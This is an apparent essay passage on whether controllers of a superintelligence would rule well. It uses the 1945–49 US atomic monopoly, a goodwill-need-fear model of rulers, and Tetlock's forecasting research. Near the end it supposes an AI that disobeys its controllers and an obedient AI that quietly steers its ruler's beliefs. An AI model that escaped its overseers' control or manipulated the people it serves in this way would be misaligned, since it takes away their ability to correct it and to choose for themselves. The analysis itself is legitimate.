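The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. This is probably the closest precedent for one government having the only superintelligence. The main kinds of explanation led to different predictions about what the United States would do.

| Explanation | Prediction for 1945–49 |
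|---|---|
| Self-interest | The United States uses threats or war to stop a rival from getting the bomb |
| Group loyalty | It keeps the bomb for itself and cares little about foreign lives |
| Institutional limits | It doesn't start a war that Congress and voters oppose |

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, argued that a truly realistic country would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy a hostile country's ability to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

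President Truman's government tried negotiation. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and inspect all countries. No great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up its veto, and the talks failed. Meanwhile the United States kept making bombs, and it tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

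Truman never went to war to protect the American atomic monopoly. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air. Truman also sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. The deployment looked like an atomic threat, but these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs.

The prediction from self-interest failed if it meant stopping a rival by almost any means. Its defenders could reply that a war would have done too much harm to be worth fighting, but then self-interest would have fitted either decision. Group loyalty was a better predictor, since in 1946 Congress cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. However, Truman did seem to care about foreign lives. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered the military not to use another atomic bomb without his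 permission, and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing another 100,000 people. But he had let the army destroy two cities that week, so his concern did not restrain him much while he was still trying to make Japan surrender.

Institutional limits predicted the outcome best. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. A 1946 law put the bombs under a civilian commission, and Truman refused to transfer them to the military during the Berlin crisis. But these limits might not have stopped a president who badly wanted to attack the Soviet Union, since Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress to declare war.

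The test is weaker than it looks because the United States had so few bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in pieces, and 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a secret military study, the Harmon report, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people. It concluded that the attack would neither by itself make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing rapidly into Western Europe. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A purely selfish government that could not win easily, and did not expect to lose its lead soon, could have made the same choice as Truman.

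The restraint continued as the United States built many more bombs. By 1953 it had more than 1,000, while the Soviet Union had roughly 120. That September President Eisenhower wondered, in a note to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government ruled out preventive war the following year. But by then the Soviet Union could have struck back at Europe with atomic weapons. The United States never had the chance to disarm its rival safely and completely, a chance that a superintelligence might offer.

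Character may have mattered too. Truman became president partly because the Democrats chose him over Henry Wallace as their vice-presidential candidate in 1944, nine months before Roosevelt died. Wallace wanted a much more conciliatory policy towards the Soviet Union, and Truman later dismissed him for saying so in public. A president who thought like Wallace might have offered to share control on easier terms, and one who thought like Groves might have attacked.

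### Extrapolating from past rulers

cousin_it treats history as an upper limit on human goodness, while Herd considers it only indirect evidence about a ruler who, unlike any before, would be secure and well informed.

The same record of how a ruler has treated people can support opposite forecasts of how he would treat them if he controlled a superintelligence. Suppose his treatment of people is the sum of his goodwill towards them, his need for their work, which makes him treat them better, and his fear of being overthrown, which makes him treat them worse. A superintelligence would remove the need and the fear, so he would treat people worse than before if the need had the larger effect, and better if the fear did.

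| Ruler | Goodwill | Need | Fear | Treatment in the past | Treatment with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +5 | −4 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +5 | −6 | +1 | +2 |

Rulers A and B treated their subjects equally well in the past, but if they controlled a superintelligence, B would become harmful and A would not. Ruler C looked the worst of the three and would become the best. Rulers' past conduct is an upper limit on how well they would behave with a superintelligence only if need has improved their conduct more than fear has harmed it. cousin_it assumes that it has, while Herd assumes that fear has had the larger effect.

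Cases in which one of these influences was weaker don't show how someone with permanent power over everyone would act. Oil-rich rulers still had to fear revolt, and players in the dictator game were dividing only a few dollars.

Herd points out that most people are kind to their pets and children, who are almost completely in their power. Pets suit the comparison because they do little useful work and can't rebel. But people choose their pets and usually love their children. They also kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. Herd would attribute factory farming to material advantage, which a superintelligence would remove. That may be right, but many people eat meat because they like it, and a ruler could keep liking something that harmed others after it stopped being profitable.

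Forecasters may also assume that other people are like themselves. A commenter on the debate made this criticism of Herd, who finds it hard to imagine a ruler settling permanently for a dull or conservative future. The commenter compared Herd to a Christian who can't imagine anyone permanently choosing a future without God. If Miller and Ratner are right that people overestimate how selfish others are, cousin_it could be making the opposite mistake. We can't correct for either mistake just by taking the middle position, because we don't know which is larger.

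### How well experts forecast politics

If the evidence about past rulers is only indirect, forecasts based on it should not be very confident. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did only slightly better than random guessing, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many. Events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and events they were sure would happen failed to happen more than a quarter of the time.

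If Herd's 90–99% forecast is as overconfident as those of Tetlock's experts, the real chance of a good outcome might be nearer 75%. That adjustment is crude, but confident pessimists should make it too. Herd's question is also harder than most of Tetlock's, which were about familiar things such as elections and economic growth. Statistical rules do well on those questions because the future usually resembles the recent past, but no one has governed with a superintelligence, so there is no record to extrapolate from.

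Tetlock later found that some people forecast much better than others. In a tournament that began in 2011, the best forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, kept their lead from year to year. But they could learn from their mistakes because most of the questions had answers within about a year, and nobody can practise this way on questions about the controllers of superintelligence.

In 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues had superforecasters and specialists debate long-term risks for several months. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters had a good record on other questions, but that did not make them good at predicting AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,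 and it did so in July 2025.

### Whether anyone will hold such power

Some people think AI will spread too slowly for anyone to gain this much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a technology is much quicker than putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and think people will have time to adapt and will stay in control. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would itself concentrate power.

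Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's 2025 AI plan, partly agrees. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, but that building it into physical systems would take decades. He worried that the military was adopting AI too slowly. Federal agencies that cut staff often can't spend the savings on AI, because the money for AI comes from a separate budget. But Ball said young officials were using AI on their personal accounts to get around the rules, so people may rely on it more than official adoption suggests. He doesn't think slow adoption rules out dangerous concentrations of power, and said an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem.

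Events in 2026 have weakened the case that AI will be adopted slowly, at least where power is concerned. Months after Ball's interview, the Defense Department wanted Claude for military work badly enough to punish Anthropic over the terms. AI companies can also use their own systems immediately to develop better ones, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Anthropic's 14-day wait was meant to address this concern. If AI controlled enough weapons, communications and computers, a would-be ruler would not need it to have transformed the whole economy.

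Slow adoption could still change who ends up in control. If a lead in AI took ten years to turn into military power, rivals would have time to catch up, and voters and courts would have time to act. There would probably be several controllers, each needing workers and allies. Incentives and constraints would then predict their conduct better than their motives would, as they did for Truman's government.

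The other challenge is that the controllers may not actually control the AI, in which case their motives would hardly matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a controller would use an obedient AI well, but only a 70% chance that the AI would obey. The chance of a good outcome through the controller's choices is then 63%. Herd prefers few controllers partly because one of many competing developers might build an AI that nobody could control. Without that danger, Herd would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power.

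The chance that an AI obeys its controller may also depend on who the controller is. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have an 80% chance of getting obedient AI, while the other half rush and have a 40% chance. Two-thirds of the developers with obedient AI will then be careful. So forecasts that assume obedience should perhaps expect controllers to be somewhat more cautious than developers in general. But cautious controllers aren't necessarily kind, since a tyrant also has good reason to make sure that his AI obeys him.

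Even an obedient AI would have to interpret its orders. If a ruler simply told it to make life better for everyone, as Herd suggests, the result would depend on how the AI interpreted "better". The commenter who criticised Herd noted that an AI could steer a ruler towards Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology as easily as towards the philosophy Herd expects, and could truthfully tell him that he would find it fulfilling. The ruler might approve of every step and still end up with beliefs he would never have chosen by himself. To predict his conduct, forecasters would also have to study the people who trained the AI.
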